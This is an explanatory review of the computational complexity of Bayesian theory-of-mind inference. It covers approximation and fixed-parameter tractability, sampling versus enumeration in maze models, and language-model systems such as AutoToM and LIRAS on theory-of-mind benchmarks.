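In the 2000s, several cognitive scientists accepted that exact Bayesian inference is intractable but argued that people could approximate it efficiently. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij replied in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011) that "approximation by itself cannot guarantee tractability". They do not deny that people approximate, but they argue that the hardness proofs cover approximation too, so saying that people approximate does not by itself explain how they infer so much so quickly.

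They concede that an approximation may run fast and perform well when a researcher programs it. They argue that the researcher's model then covers more inputs than those on which the program succeeds. The inputs on which it succeeds must have some feature that makes them easy, and an explanation of human speed must include that feature.

The theory of fixed-parameter tractability offers a way to find such features. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a feature k if some method solves it in time proportional to:

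f(k) × nᶜ

Here n is the size of the input and c is a constant. The function f may grow exponentially or faster, but it depends only on k, so large inputs are manageable as long as k stays small. Treewidth is one such feature for the most probable explanation if each variable has a limited number of values. When treewidth is also small, the exact calculation is tractable, so approximation isn't needed to make the problem easy.

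Blokpoel (2010), in the master's thesis *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, also questions what it means to claim that people approximate Bayesian inference. If people use a fast approximation, that approximation describes their thinking better than the original model does, so researchers should specify it and analyse how its running time grows. Until they do, the claim is vague, because an observer who keeps one guess at a time will make different mistakes from one who treats desires and beliefs as independent.

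### Nearly as probable, similar or probably correct

The word "approximate" can also describe different guarantees about the answer. *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference* (Kwisthout and van Rooij, 2013) distinguishes three.

The colleague in the earlier example walks five steps towards the kitchen, which she believes has either the coffee or the tea. Suppose she chooses coffee slightly more often than tea, so that "wants coffee, thinks it is in the kitchen" has a posterior probability of 0.55 and "wants tea, thinks it is in the kitchen" has almost all of the remaining 0.45.

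- **Value approximation** finds an explanation that is nearly as probable as the best one. The tea explanation is 82 per cent as probable, but it differs from the best explanation on both her desire and her belief.
- **Structure approximation** finds an explanation with similar content. "Wants coffee, thinks it is in the other room" agrees with the best explanation about her desire, but its probability is only about 1 in 100,000.
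- **Expectation approximation** probably finds the best explanation, but guarantees nothing about the answer when it fails. If the observer takes the more common explanation in 101 draws from the posterior, it will be the best one about 84 per cent of the time.

*Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2015) adds a fourth meaning of approximation, finding an explanation that ranks among the m most probable, and shows that all four are intractable in general. For structure approximation, guaranteeing the correct value of even one variable is NP-hard. For expectation approximation, the proof assumes that randomized algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP quickly and reliably, which most computer scientists also accept.

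The restrictions that make approximation easier differ across its four meanings. Under a stronger assumption about how long satisfiability takes to solve, Kwisthout shows that no general method can approximate quickly by value, structure or rank when treewidth is high. Expectation approximation can sometimes succeed even then. If the observer has seen nothing yet and wants to know which of two outcomes is more likely, simulating the network forwards works at any treewidth, provided the two probabilities are clearly different. In mentalizing, this case corresponds to predicting someone's action rather than inferring the reasons for it.

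### When a few samples are enough

Kwisthout and van Rooij analyze a case where approximation makes an intractable problem tractable. Their network contains intermediate variables, which the observer neither sees nor needs to explain. When a colleague walks down the corridor, these might include whether it is raining, whether her last meeting ran late and whether her boss is in. Twenty such yes-or-no variables have 1,048,576 possible combinations of values.

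The problem is to find the explanation that is best in the most settings. This differs from the most probable explanation because every setting counts equally, however improbable it is. The approximation draws some settings at random, finds the best explanation for each, and picks the explanation that is best most often.

The number of samples depends on how often the intermediate variables change the answer. Kwisthout and van Rooij measure this by relevancy, the probability that two random settings have different best explanations. Suppose only coffee and tea are possible, and coffee is the best explanation in a share s of the settings. The Chernoff bound, a standard limit on sampling error, shows that the majority will be wrong with probability at most δ if the number of samples is at least:

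N = ln(1/δ) / (2 × (s − ½)²)

With δ set at 0.05, the formula gives the following numbers.

| Settings in which coffee is the best explanation | Relevancy | Samples sufficient for 95% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.18 | 10 |
| 60% | 0.48 | 150 |
| 51% | 0.4998 | about 15,000 |
| one more than half of the 1,048,576 | almost 0.5 | about 1.6 trillion |

In the last row, the observer would do far better to go through all the settings than to sample. In the first row, ten samples replace about a million calculations, and would still be enough if there were a hundred intermediate variables.

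Each sample also requires finding the best explanation for one setting, which is quick if the treewidth is low and each variable has few values. Kwisthout and van Rooij report that the exact problem remains intractable even when all these conditions hold, so both sampling and the restrictions are necessary.

Their evidence that human inference meets the conditions is indirect. They suggest that people's mental models have low treewidth because simpler models are less likely to mistake noise for a pattern. They cite theoretical work suggesting that relevancy is low, but know of no study that has measured it in people.

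### Inferring many goals at once

The hardness results above concern Bayesian networks in general, but inference is easier in some models of other people's minds. Blokpoel shows that Baker and colleagues' 2009 models of goal inference have a treewidth of at most 5, however long the observer watches, so exact inference in them is tractable.

Those models allow the person only one goal at a time, possibly in the service of a larger one. Blokpoel gives the example of a mother who hears her son's stomach rumble and sees him search the kitchen, reject a sour apple and happily eat a candy bar. She infers that he was hungry and wanted something sweet. A single goal variable could represent this with a separate value for each combination of goals, but the number of values would grow exponentially with the number of goals. Blokpoel instead gives each goal its own variable and lets any action depend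 on several of them.

Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues prove in *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* that finding the most probable combination of goals in this model is NP-hard. They translate a satisfiability puzzle into a person's goals and actions. Each variable becomes a goal that the person either has or lacks, and each condition becomes an action that the person takes exactly when the condition is true. For example, a colleague might go to the kitchen if she wants coffee, or wants a snack, or is not avoiding her boss. The observer sees the person take all of these actions. Any combination of goals that explains them all solves the puzzle, so a fast method for inferring the person's goals would also solve satisfiability quickly.

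The written proof mistakenly gives every solution a probability of 1, when several solutions would have to share the probability. The result still holds, because the most probable combination is a solution whenever one exists. The proof also takes the probability of each action as given, so the difficulty of planning is additional to the difficulty it establishes.

### Which restrictions make goal inference tractable

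Blokpoel and colleagues then asked which features of the problem make it difficult. They returned to the question in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* (Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues, 2014) and obtained stricter results, which Zeppi and Blokpoel summarise. The table compares the two sets of results with what the arguments support.

| Restriction | Enough alone, 2010 | Enough alone, 2014 | What the arguments support |
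|---|---|---|---|
| Few goal variables | yes | no | Enough if each goal also has few values |
| Few values per goal | no | no | Not enough: the puzzle needs only two values per goal |
| Few observed actions | no | no | Not enough if goals can influence each other |
| Few available actions | no | no | Not enough: the puzzle needs only two values per action |
| A highly probable best explanation | yes | no known result | Depends on which probability is high |

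The disagreement about the number of goals comes from the 2010 proofs' assumption that every variable has a limited number of values. With k goals and g values each, the observer can test all gᵏ combinations against the observed actions. Three goals have 27 combinations if each has three values, and a billion if each has 1,000. Both k and g therefore have to stay small for this to be practical. *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout, 2022) studies the same question for Bayesian networks in general and introduces a complexity class, W[1]PP, for inference with few variables.

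The 2010 proof about observed actions has a gap. It encodes the puzzle in a single action, but the table of that action's probabilities needs a row for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of n yes-or-no goals. Writing the table would take exponential time, so this is not a valid reduction. The conclusion is still correct if goals can influence each other, as the framework allows. The links between goals can then encode the puzzle's conditions, and the observer sees one action that the person takes only if all the conditions are true.

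Combining restrictions does not always make the problem tractable either. Zeppi and Blokpoel report that it remains intractable with few observed actions, few available actions, and either few goals or few values per goal, but not both. They list two combinations that make it tractable: few goals with few values each, and a highly probable best explanation with few values per goal.

### What "highly probable" has to mean

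The result about probable explanations relies on a 2002 algorithm by Bodlaender, van den Eijkhof and van der Gaag. In Kwisthout's 2011 survey, the relevant probability is the joint probability of the explanation and the observations, which is the likelihood times the prior, before dividing by Z. In the original coffee example, the leading hypothesis has a joint probability of 0.225 and a posterior of 0.75.

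If this joint probability is at least q, a simple search will find the best explanation quickly. The search fills in the variables one at a time, causes before effects, and drops any partial explanation whose probability falls below q. The partial explanations at each stage are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most 1 and at most 1/q explanations can survive, which means four when q is 0.225. Goals don't need to have only a few possible values, because the search tries each value only once for each surviving partial explanation.

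An explanation can be hard to find even when its posterior probability is high. A properly designed sudoku has exactly one solution, so that solution has a posterior probability of 1 given the clues. Yet no known method solves every sudoku quickly as the grids get larger. Similarly, a person's actions might fit only one combination of goals, and that combination might still be very hard for an observer to find.

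This matters for mentalizing because the joint probability shrinks as the observer sees more behaviour. After 20 good moves across the open floor in Pöppel and Kopp's mazes, that probability is at most 4 × 10⁻⁷, and the limit on surviving partial explanations is about 2.4 million. The guarantee is then of little use, even though the observer may be nearly certain where the person is going.

### Typical cases and social conventions

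Everyday inference may be much easier than the worst case, since people's behavior rarely resembles a satisfiability problem. The particle filters described earlier support this, because they often found the true goal in puzzles with far too many states to list. These results are consistent with the proofs, but they do not show that hard cases are rare outside the tests, and someone who wants to hide a goal has a reason to create them.

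Zeppi and Blokpoel examine a reason why everyday cases might be easy. According to the mindshaping hypothesis, developed by the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki, imitation, teaching and social norms make people more alike and so easier to understand. On this view, people are quick at mentalizing partly because their culture keeps the problems simple.

Zeppi and Blokpoel compare the suggested effects of culture with the restrictions in the table. Rituals might keep the number of observed actions small, and shared customs might limit the actions available, but neither restriction makes goal inference tractable. Habits and codified practices might limit how many goals people pursue at once, and teaching and norms might make behaviour less ambiguous. These effects could help, but both tractable combinations also require few values per goal, and Zeppi and Blokpoel know of no mindshaping mechanism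 that would ensure this. Even people who share nearly all their possible goals could have a huge number of them. An observer might consider only the relevant goals, but working out which are relevant is itself a notoriously hard problem.

Conventions may help more than this analysis suggests, because they make actions predictable. Suppose a custom makes each of 20 steps 99 per cent probable for someone with a particular goal, and half of all people have that goal. The joint probability of the goal and all 20 steps is 0.41, so the search keeps at most two partial explanations at each stage, however many values each goal has. This would apply to someone queuing for coffee, but not to someone who wanders around the office and turns back twice.

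Blokpoel proposes testing the theory by measuring how quickly people infer goals from behaviour that varies in ambiguity. The test would also need to vary how predictable the behaviour is, because a surprising route can point clearly to one goal and still be hard to explain.

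## What the same approximation does for simple and for complex models

Hardness proofs describe how computation grows with problem size, so they don't show whether approximation is worthwhile for a model with 4 or 192 hypotheses. Pöppel and Kopp expected approximation to speed up both simple and complex models, though they wrote that the benefits "will not apply linearly to all models". They did not test this, but their maze models make a good test case because the simplest model uses 4 hypotheses and the full model uses 192 to describe the same walks.

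Shorter planning reduces the computation for every hypothesis, so it speeds up simple and complex models by about the same factor. Likewise, in the Block Words timings from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a more thorough planner slowed exact inference and the filter with 20 particles about fivefold, and the filter with two particles fourfold. Evaluating fewer hypotheses, by contrast, can save a lot of computation when the list is long but very little when it is short.

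### Draws from the prior and draws from the posterior

How much sampling narrows the gap between models depends on the distribution it draws from. The least informed observer draws from the prior, and the best informed draws independently from the exact posterior, which usually takes too much computation. The table gives the number of draws in each case. The prior column assumes that the behaviour rules out every hypothesis but one.

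| Model | Hypotheses to enumerate | Prior draws for a 95% chance of including the true hypothesis | Posterior draws for a standard error of at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest, or true-goal | 4 | 11 | 100 |
| True-world | 96 | 287 | 100 |
| Full | 192 | 574 | 100 |
| Simplest, with eight exits | 8 | 23 | 100 |
| Full, with eight exits | 645,120 | about 1.9 million | 100 |

Sampling from the prior barely changes the gap in computation between the full model and the simplest one. The full model has 48 times as many hypotheses and needs 52 times as many draws. In every row, sampling also takes nearly three times as much computation as enumeration. Storing results to avoid repeated work would only reduce sampling's computation to about that of enumeration, in the smaller models as well as the full one, because the observer would still evaluate an average of 3.8 of the 4 hypotheses in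 a smaller model and 91 of the 96 in the full model.

With ideal draws from the posterior, the number of draws needed no longer depends on the size of the model. But the gap closes partly because sampling makes the small model slower, replacing four evaluations and an exact answer with 100 draws and a rough one. For the full model, 100 draws take about half the work of enumeration, or about 1/6,450 of it with eight exits. Sampling therefore doesn't help a model with four hypotheses, and it can help a simplified model only if that model is still large.

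When the models use the same number of draws, their computing times differ only because of the time each draw takes. In the mazes, the time per draw is similar. Dividing the published times by four gives about 0.30 milliseconds per exit for the model of someone who knows the walls and 0.34 for the model of someone who does not. The difference can be much larger when the added variable requires a harder kind of planning, as beliefs about unseen places do.

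The question also has to be the same in both models. The statement "She is heading for the top left exit" stays the same however many hypotheses a model contains, but the probability of a complete combination of desire and beliefs tends to shrink as the model grows. If 48 combinations fit a walk equally well, each has a probability of 1/48. Chatterjee and Diaconis have a separate theorem for small probabilities, which requires the error to be small relative to the probability itself. For draws from the posterior, the theorem's threshold is one divided by the probability, which is 48 draws here. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the probability takes about 4,700 draws.

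### What decides where a real method falls

Most samplers do better than the prior and worse than ideal draws. For importance sampling, the number of draws is roughly exp(D), where D is the KL divergence of the posterior from the proposal. In the maze models, D has two parts:

D = D(destination) + average D(everything else, given the destination)

The simplest model has only the first part, because the desired colour determines the destination. The full model has both. If the observer draws from the prior and the person walks to the top left exit without revealing anything else, the second part is zero, exp(D) is 4 in both models, and 11 draws are enough for either. In the full model, exp(D) doubles to 8 if the walk also shows that the person knows the walls, and reaches 192 if the behaviour eventually leaves only one hypothesis.

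An extra mental variable, such as the person's beliefs, therefore adds draws only to the extent that an observer can learn about it from the person's behaviour. Unfortunately, the full model is also most useful when the observer can learn a lot about that variable.

The KL divergence, D, can understate how many more draws a large model needs than a small one. Suppose the posterior gives one hypothesis a probability of one half and spreads the rest evenly. Then exp(D) is only 6 times as large for 192 hypotheses as for 4, but the observer needs 52 times as many draws to be equally sure of including the leading hypothesis. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that the KL divergence averages the logarithms of the weights, which dampens rare, very large weights, whereas the chi-squared divergence is sensitive to them. The guarantee in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* uses the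 chi-squared divergence and requires many more draws than the average squared weight, when the weights are scaled to average 1. The average squared weight is 1.3 for the small model and 48 for the large one, a ratio of 36, which is closer to the actual ratio of 52.

For MCMC, the number of steps per independent draw matters most, and extra variables can increase it too. A chain can get stuck on one explanation when a different desire, paired with a different belief, explains the same walk equally well. A simpler model that fixes the belief by assumption leaves only one good explanation, so the chain can't get stuck this way, but the assumed belief may be wrong.

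An observer could also keep only one guess at a time. Pöppel (2018), in *Towards Satisficing Mental Models for Behavior Understanding*, describes a sampler that holds one value for each belief and keeps or changes it depending on how well it explains the behaviour. Each move then takes about one evaluation in any model, but the sampler may take much longer to reach a good guess in a large model. If it replaces each bad guess with a fresh draw from the prior, and only one hypothesis fits, it finds that hypothesis after an average of 4 tries in the simplest model and 192 in the full one. With one try per move, it would have a 27 per cent chance of finding the hypothesis during a 60-move walk in the full model.

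### When approximation is slower than enumeration

A sampler has other work to do besides evaluating hypotheses. It generates random numbers, calculates weights, and may resample or discard early steps. It saves time only if:

set-up time + draws × time per draw < hypotheses × time per hypothesis

The simplest maze model takes 1.20 milliseconds per move in total, so a sampler whose set-up takes longer than that would be slower even if its draws took no time. The same set-up would be short compared with the full model's 33.22 milliseconds.

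On a short list of words, the Block Words filter would save little or no time compared with exact inference. Exact inference took 7.31 seconds per action on lists of 145 to 807 words, or between 0.009 and 0.05 seconds per word. At that rate, a list of five words would take between 0.05 and 0.25 seconds, while the filter took 0.08 seconds with two particles and 0.26 with ten. The filter does extra work for each particle because it checks every newly proposed word against all the moves so far. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that its total running time can therefore grow with the square of the number of moves, although reusing earlier results keeps the growth closer to linear in practice.

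Parallel hardware also favours enumeration, as it did in the wildfire model, because an MCMC chain has to take its steps in order.

Research on other discrete models has found similar results. *Exact Bayesian Inference on Discrete Models via Probability Generating Functions* (2023) compares an exact method with six sampling algorithms. The samplers used 1,000 or 10,000 draws, because much smaller samples were unusable and much larger ones took far longer than the exact method.

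Sampling isn't necessarily better for large problems either. *Exact Recursive Probabilistic Programming* (2022) tests programs that analyse strings of words with a probabilistic grammar. Two exact systems came within 0.000001 per cent of the true answer in a fraction of the time that general-purpose sampling took, and sampling did worse as the strings got longer. The exact systems are fast because they use structure in the problem, much as forward recursion does with histories of mental states.

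The project page for *memo* advises modellers to check that they need MCMC or a particle filter, since fast enumeration is often enough. For an unlimited set of hypotheses, it suggests enumerating a truncated list, such as the million shortest programs. Truncating the list is also an approximation, because it gives every hypothesis outside the list a probability of zero.

### Computational error and model error

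A faster calculation does not improve the model behind it. If P(a) is the probability that exact calculation would give to a move, and P̂(a) is the sampler's estimate, the surprise splits into two terms:

−ln P̂(a) = −ln P(a) + ln(P(a) / P̂(a))

The first term is the surprise under exact calculation. It includes any error in the model itself, and only a different model can reduce this term. The second term is the computational error, which approaches zero as the number of samples grows.

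Suppose a person crosses an open room with an exit beyond each corner, none of them yet in view. Pöppel and Kopp's full model treats all four destinations as equally likely throughout. Each move leads towards two of them and away from the other two, so the model gives every move a probability of 0.25. Ten moves towards the top left corner then have a total negative log-likelihood of 13.9 nats. The simplest model infers the destination from the moves, soon gives each good move a probability close to 0.48, and reaches a total of at most 8.8 nats. Drawing a million samples from the full model would only bring the estimated probability of each move closer to 0.25.

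Sampling noise makes the average score slightly worse. If the true probability is 0.25 and the estimate is 0.2 half the time and 0.3 the other half, the estimate is right on average, but the average surprise is 1.41 nats instead of 1.39. A sampler whose estimated probabilities are right on average therefore can't be expected to do better than the full model's mean of 43.70 nats.

That limit applies to a sampler that, like the published model, keeps separate probabilities for the exit, the colours and the walls. A particle filter would normally keep complete combinations of all three and weight each one by the person's moves. It would approach the exact joint posterior, which does indicate where the person is heading. Such a filter might well predict better than the published model, but the improvement would come from the corrected updating, and enumeration with the same correction would improve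 just as much.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' results separate the two kinds of error quite clearly. Extra particles made the filter more consistent but no more accurate on average. A better planner, which is part of the model, improved even the exact calculation, which has no sampling error.

An approximation can occasionally do better than the exact calculation, as the Block Words filter did, but only when its errors happen to offset the model's own errors, which an observer cannot rely on.

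### Averaging the three specialised models

The Bayesian average of the three specialised models improves on the full model's predictions by changing the model. It works in four steps.

1. Give each model a weight of one third.
2. Predict the next move with the weighted average of the three predictions.
3. Multiply each model's weight by the probability it gave to the actual move, then rescale the weights to add up to one.
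4. Repeat from step 2.

If the three models give a whole walk the probabilities P₁, P₂ and P₃, this procedure gives it (P₁ + P₂ + P₃) / 3. The sum is at least as large as its largest term, so the mixture's probability is at least a third of the best model's. Taking negative logarithms gives:

surprise of the mixture ≤ surprise of the best model + ln 3

The excess is therefore at most 1.10 nats over a walk of any length. It is 0.41 nats if two models tie and the third is far behind, and zero if all three tie. The mixture can never do better than the best of the three models, because an average cannot exceed its largest term.

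The switching model's reported score on each walk is the score of one of these three models, so adding 1.10 to its mean scores gives an upper bound on the mixture's mean scores. The table compares mean surprise in nats and time per move.

| Model | All walks | No uncertainty | Destination uncertainty | Path uncertainty | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, measured | 43.70 | 29.14 | 48.89 | 53.14 | 33.22 |
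| Switching, as reported | 34.19 | 13.08 | 48.80 | 40.86 | 2.60 |
| Mixture, derived ceiling | 35.28 | 14.18 | 49.90 | 41.96 | about 4.07 |

The last row is derived from the published results, not from an experiment. Its time is the sum of the three specialised models' times, and updating the three weights should add very little. The mixture's score does not benefit from hindsight, unlike the switching model's reported score.

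The ceiling is 8.4 nats below the full model's mean overall, though not with destination uncertainty. It is also slightly below the mean of 35.59 nats, weighted by the number of walks in each condition, for an observer who knows each participant's condition and always uses the matching specialised model. The mixture can do better without this information because some people's behaviour did not fit their condition, for example when they found the right exit by luck.

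The mixture is about eight times as fast as the full model was in the study, but takes 56 per cent longer than switching. The simplest and true-world models use the same walking distances, so calculating these once would reduce the mixture's total time to about 2.9 milliseconds. The full model could be nearly as fast if it also reused distances, so accuracy is a stronger argument for the mixture than speed.

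The mixture is itself fairly flexible, since its components cover 100 of the full model's 192 combinations of desire and belief. But it starts with at least a third of its probability on the four combinations in which the person knows everything, compared with 2 per cent in the full model, and it updates its weights after each move. A model can therefore allow for many mental states and still predict well if it starts with enough probability on the common ones and updates after each move.

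## Systems that choose a smaller model and approximate within it

An observer can simplify a model and approximate its posterior at the same time. Pöppel and Kopp describe their switching model as changing "discrete assumptions about certain belief states" when surprise grows. Each specialised model fixes some variables of the full model, so switching amounts to changing the fixed values. The sampler Pöppel proposed in 2018 changes such values directly, using a "win stay, lose switch" rule for its guesses about someone's beliefs.

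### What it takes to turn switching into sampling

A rule of this kind can produce exact draws from the posterior if the replacement guesses come from the right distribution. Suppose the current guess h is a draw from the observer's current probabilities P(h). After an action *a*, the observer keeps h with probability P(a | h) and otherwise draws a new guess from the updated posterior. The probability of ending up with h is then:

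P(h) × P(a | h) + (1 − Z) × P(h | a) = Z × P(h | a) + (1 − Z) × P(h | a) = P(h | a)

In the coffee example, Z is 0.3, so the observer keeps the original guess 30 per cent of the time. The observer ends up with the leading hypothesis 75 per cent of the time, which matches the exact posterior. If the replacements came from the prior instead, the observer would end up with the leading hypothesis 40 per cent of the time.

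Drawing from the updated posterior usually requires the calculation that the observer wanted to avoid, but with only three models it takes little extra work. The switching model already computes each model's total surprise at every re-evaluation. If the totals are 21, 15 and 18 nats and the priors are equal, the posterior probabilities are 0.2, 95.0 and 4.7 per cent. The switching model always picks the second model, while a sampler would pick it 95 per cent of the time.

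The three specialised models leave out the 92 combinations in which the person is wrong about the colours and does not know the walls. A sampler that changes each belief separately could also reach these, though it would have more alternatives to search.

### Do people switch or sample?

In the 2023 thesis *Models for Satisficing Mentalizing*, Pöppel uses data from studies of human observers to test several strategies for switching between models. Pöppel reports that choosing a model to suit the situation greatly reduces computation and predicts behaviour more accurately, and argues that people also switch between methods. Pöppel and Kopp name two things that seem to trigger a switch: a question that draws attention to someone's mental state, and the kind of decision the observed person faces.

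The evidence about questions comes from the 2019 study in which people watched recordings of maze players. Pöppel and Kopp asked one group whether the player knew the colours before asking about the player's destination. That group answered "I do not know" about the destination 14.9 per cent of the time, compared with 4.7 per cent in the other group. The two groups' answers differed significantly at 12 of the 22 points.

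The question did not make people reason much more like a model in which the player starts without knowing the colours. The correlation with that model was 0.40 without the question and 0.45 with it, while the correlation with the model that assumes the player knows the colours rose from 0.85 to 0.91.

The crude sampling model correlated best with both groups, partly because it draws new guesses from a prior that strongly favours nearby exits. With the setting that best fitted the group without the question, an exit two steps nearer is about 45 times as likely to be the next guess. When Pöppel and Kopp made the model that assumes the player knows the colours favour nearby exits too, its correlation rose from 0.85 to 0.93, almost matching the original sampler's 0.94. The same change raised the sampler's correlation to 0.98.

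Pöppel and Kopp also counted how often each model matched individual answers, but the published counts are hard to interpret. For one recording, they report 4.5 matches out of 6 for a model that guesses evenly among four exits, although such a model should match little more than a quarter of the answers.

The study shows quite clearly that people project their own knowledge onto others, but it did not include a switching model and offers little reason to prefer switching over sampling as an explanation. People rarely answered "I do not know," which suggests that they consider one destination at a time, as a sampler with a single guess would. The effect of the question suggests that their method depends on the situation. Both could be true. Correlations with group averages cannot distinguish these accounts, because many people who each hold one guess can produce the same average as people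 who each weigh every possibility.

### Merging models that lead to the same decision

The switching model changes its assumptions after behaviour becomes surprising. In *Minimal Mental Models*, Pynadath and Marsella (2007) instead remove in advance any distinctions that don't affect what the observer should do.

Their example models school bullying in PsychSim, a tool for simulating social situations. A bully deciding whether to pick on a classmate has to predict how the teacher would respond. The bully describes the teacher by the weight she gives to the interests of the bully, an onlooker and the victim. If the weights add up to one, there are 66 possible teachers when the weights vary in steps of 0.1, and 5,151 when they vary in steps of 0.01.

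The simplest version of the method keeps one model for each distinct way the teacher might behave:

1. Take a candidate teacher and work out her best policy, which specifies a response to each of the four combinations of what the bully and the onlooker might do. She has seven possible responses, so there are 7⁴, or 2,401, policies.
2. Compare this policy with those of the models already on the list.
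3. Add the candidate only if her policy is new.

Pynadath and Marsella applied this approach to 66 kinds of bully, who differed in how much they cared about power, approval and hurting the victim. Eight kinds of bully needed only 4 of the 66 teacher models, and the other 58 needed 5. Across all 4,356 pairings of bully and teacher, the teacher chose only 8 different policies.

Merging models that predict the same behaviour does not make predictions less accurate if the observer adds their prior probabilities. In the coffee example, three of the four hypotheses predict a walk to the lounge. An observer who merges them has two hypotheses, with priors of 0.25 and 0.75. After a walk to the kitchen, the posterior for the leading hypothesis is 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.075), or 0.75, the same as without merging. But the observer can no longer tell how likely the colleague is to want coffee, because the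 merged hypothesis includes both drinks.

Two looser rules can also merge models that predict different behaviour. The first merges them if confusing them would not reduce the observer's expected utility. The second also merges them if the reduction would be below a fixed threshold.

The method saves computation when the bully later updates his beliefs about the teacher, but finding the short list requires first working out a policy for every candidate. Because complete policies grow exponentially with the number of steps planned ahead, *Utilizing Partial Policies for Identifying Equivalence of Behavioral Models* (Zeng et al., 2011) compares only the early part of each policy and checks how far apart the agents' beliefs are where that part ends. Pynadath and Marsella suggest comparing policies in a random sample of situations, but this can merge models by mistake. If two models of the teacher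 respond differently in only one of the four situations and the bully checks two at random, he will miss the difference half the time.

The short list is also specific to one decision. If the bully gains a new option, such as apologising, two teachers who were previously interchangeable may respond to it differently, and the list won't reflect this until someone rebuilds it.

### AutoToM: enlarge the model if the answer is uncertain

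Whereas Pynadath and Marsella reduce a large set of models, *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) starts with a small model and adds to it. It relies mostly on a language model, GPT-4o in the main tests, to answer questions about people in stories and videos.

1. The language model lists what happened, what people did and what they said, in order.
2. It proposes the smallest model that could answer the question, using only the last time step.
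3. It suggests a few possible values for each hidden variable, such as a belief or a goal, and the system drops values that fit badly.
4. It estimates the probabilities that link the variables, and ordinary code combines them into a posterior.
5. If the answer is too uncertain, the system tries adding a goal, a belief, an observation or one person's beliefs about another's mind. It keeps the addition that improves the model's score most.
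6. If the score is still too low, the system adds the previous time step and repeats the process.

The score rewards certainty and penalises size:

score = −(entropy of the answer) − 0.02 × (number of hidden variables)

The entropy is zero when the answer is certain and 0.693 when two options are equally likely. The system accepts a score of −0.693 or higher, so an even split always fails, but an answer can pass without being very certain. With two options, a probability of about 0.64 for the likelier one is enough if the model has two hidden variables, and about 0.67 if it has three.

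In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowing, and she starts arranging them. The first model includes what she might have seen and believed, but not what she did. It gives a probability of 0.5 that she thinks the roses are fresh, and scores −0.733. Adding her action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet raises the probability to 0.97 and the score to −0.195.

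Zhang and colleagues tested the system on five benchmarks. The third column of results gives the best score among three models designed for extended reasoning: DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini-high and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-4o alone | Best reasoning model | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | Objects that move while someone is away | 77.0% | 89.4% | 88.3% |
| BigToM | Beliefs and actions in everyday stories | 82.4% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
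| MMToM-QA | One person searching an apartment | 44.0% | 64.7% | 83.0% |
| MuMA-ToM | People helping or hindering each other | 63.6% | 82.6% | 81.4% |
| Hi-ToM | Beliefs about beliefs, up to four levels | 50.0% | 75.0% | 72.5% |

AutoToM averaged 82.4 per cent, compared with 74.2 per cent for the best of the three reasoning models. Against the top-scoring reasoning model on each benchmark, it was ahead only on MMToM-QA, which has long records of behaviour. It tied on BigToM and was 1 to 3 percentage points behind on the others. Newer language models have reduced the need for such systems on some tasks. Liao and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 alone scores 87.0 per cent on Hi-ToM and 85.5 per cent on MuMA-ToM, but only 73.8 per cent on MMToM-QA.

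Removing parts of the system shows what its choice of model contributes. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model processes and generates, so their number roughly measures computation.

| Version | Average accuracy | Tokens per question | Language-model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 82.4% | 10,000 | 27 |
| Never adds variables | 77.5% | 9,300 | 24 |
| Uses only the last time step | 69.1% | 6,700 | 16 |
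| Always uses every time step | 77.9% | 19,000 | 47 |
| Uses a POMDP for every question | 72.6% | 13,100 | 30 |
| Keeps badly fitting values | 81.2% | 15,300 | 44 |

Using every time step took nearly twice as much computation and made the answers less accurate, probably because the language model's errors multiply over the steps. The POMDP's lower accuracy came mostly from ToMi and MuMA-ToM, and it did almost as well as the complete system on BigToM and MMToM-QA. Its result is therefore stronger evidence for choosing a suitable model than for choosing a small one.

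Zhang and colleagues also combined AutoToM with a particle filter to help a simulated person with housework. The filter keeps up to 20 possible goals and drops any with a probability below 10 per cent. At most ten can therefore remain after an update, and if all 20 were equally likely, the filter would drop them all. Tasks finished 27.7 per cent faster with this helper, compared with 6.8 per cent when GPT-4o inferred the goals on its own.

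The main weakness of AutoToM's rule is that it measures how certain an answer is but not how well the model explains the behaviour. In another story, a chef called Kofi puts peanut butter in a soup, and an apprentice replaces it with tomato paste. AutoToM wrongly assumed that Kofi had seen the tomato paste and rated it "highly probable" that he believed it was there. It corrected the answer only after a person pointed out that the story gave no information about what Kofi saw.

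Results with weaker language models suggest that such errors can be common. When Liao and colleagues ran AutoToM with InternVL3.5-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, it scored only 30 per cent on MuMA-ToM. It used about 8,300 tokens per question, compared with 13,600 with GPT-4o, so low accuracy did not lead to a longer search. On Hi-ToM, AutoToM with InternVL3.5-8B scored 35 per cent and used 323,000 tokens per question, compared with 12,000 with GPT-4o. One likely reason for the increase is that its answers stayed uncertain, so the system kept enlarging the Bayesian model.

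### A language model that writes the agent model

AutoToM gets every probability from a language model. LIRAS, the system in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), instead uses a language model to write a program, then does the inference with a planner and Bayes' rule. Its inputs are written instructions and an animation of someone moving around a grid.

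1. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fairly small language model that can also read images, writes the rules of the environment in a standard planning language.
2. It lists the goals, beliefs, rewards and costs of actions that the person might have, and states what the person can see.
3. It reads each image one cell at a time, and the system works out the person's actions from the changes.
4. An inference program enumerates every combination on the list, finds the shortest routes to each goal, and updates the probabilities with the Boltzmann rule and Bayes' rule.

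The approximation comes mainly from the choice of model, and within that model the program evaluates every listed hypothesis. It also simplifies how people plan when they cannot see everything. It averages an action's value over the situations they consider possible, as if they would learn the truth immediately afterwards. This avoids the hard planning problem but assigns no value to a detour made only to look around.

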